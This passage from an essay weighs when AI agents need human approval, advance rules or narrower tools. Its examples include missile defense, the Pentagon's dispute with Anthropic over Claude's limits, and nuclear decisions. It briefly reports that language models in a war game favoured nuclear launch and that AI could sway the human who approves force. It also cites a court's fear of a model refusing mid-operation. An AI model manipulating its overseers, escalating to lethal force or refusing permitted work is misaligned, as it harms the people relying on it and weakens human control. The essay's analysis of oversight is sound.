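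But missile defense may not require a language model. Pirate Wires quotes Michael as saying that AI for Golden Dome might distinguish decoys from missiles and choose a weapon based on the trajectory. Those tasks are threat evaluation and weapon-target assignment, which existing software already does, though recognizing decoys remains difficult. Amodei could therefore be right about language models and Michael right about automatic missile defense.

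The courts have ruled on the Pentagon's response, not on whether Claude could do the job. After Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for criticizing the government. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse expects it to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

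According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court found it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The harm caused by stopping matters for any agent. Rule writers can't copy "when in doubt, do nothing" from office agents to missile defense, because an office agent that stops when unsure usually only delays its user, while a missile defense that stops lets the missile through.

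### Rules, approval or narrower tools

Anthropic and OpenAI rely on rules and isolation for most of what their coding agents do, and use a second model to review many of the riskier requests. Gopalaswamy and Dant want advance rules for interceptors in orbit. All of them have a commercial interest in automation, but their position is convincing for tasks like protecting the online shop, because the boundary limits the harm. It is less convincing when the agent needs access inside the boundary that is enough by itself to do serious damage, such as access to a company's bank account.

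Bode and Watts hold that people must be able to judge each specific use of force. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the United States, Britain, France and China have all taken this position on nuclear weapons, saying they would require human involvement in every decision to use them. Individual approval suits these decisions because they are extremely rare and can't be undone. But it is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because AI could influence the person who decides, as Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, warns. In a war game at King's College London, many leading language models quickly favored launching nuclear weapons. Under a similar policy for AI agents in an office, the user would approve only large payments, public statements and permanent deletions. If there are only a few of these a day, the user has time to read them.

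Another option is to avoid agents where a narrower tool will do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 for AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. The writer Gwern Branwen had objected to similar proposals in 2016, arguing that systems that act for themselves would win out because they would be more useful. Michael makes a military version of this argument, saying that the United States needs more autonomous drones and underwater vehicles to compete with rivals such as China.

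For weapon assignment, a narrow solver is a stronger option than an AI agent that plans. Bertsimas and Paskov report that their solver can handle thousands of interceptors, whereas the language model in Autenrieb and Ostermann's test needed at least a second to assign ten. A solver can also be connected directly to the launchers, so a military can fire automatically without an agent. Replacing the solver with an agent would bring no obvious gain in speed and would make it harder for reviewers to list what the system could do.

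Agents are more likely to outperform narrow tools at work that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as repairing unfamiliar code or running an office. The pressure to use agents is therefore strongest for work that rules set in advance cover least well.
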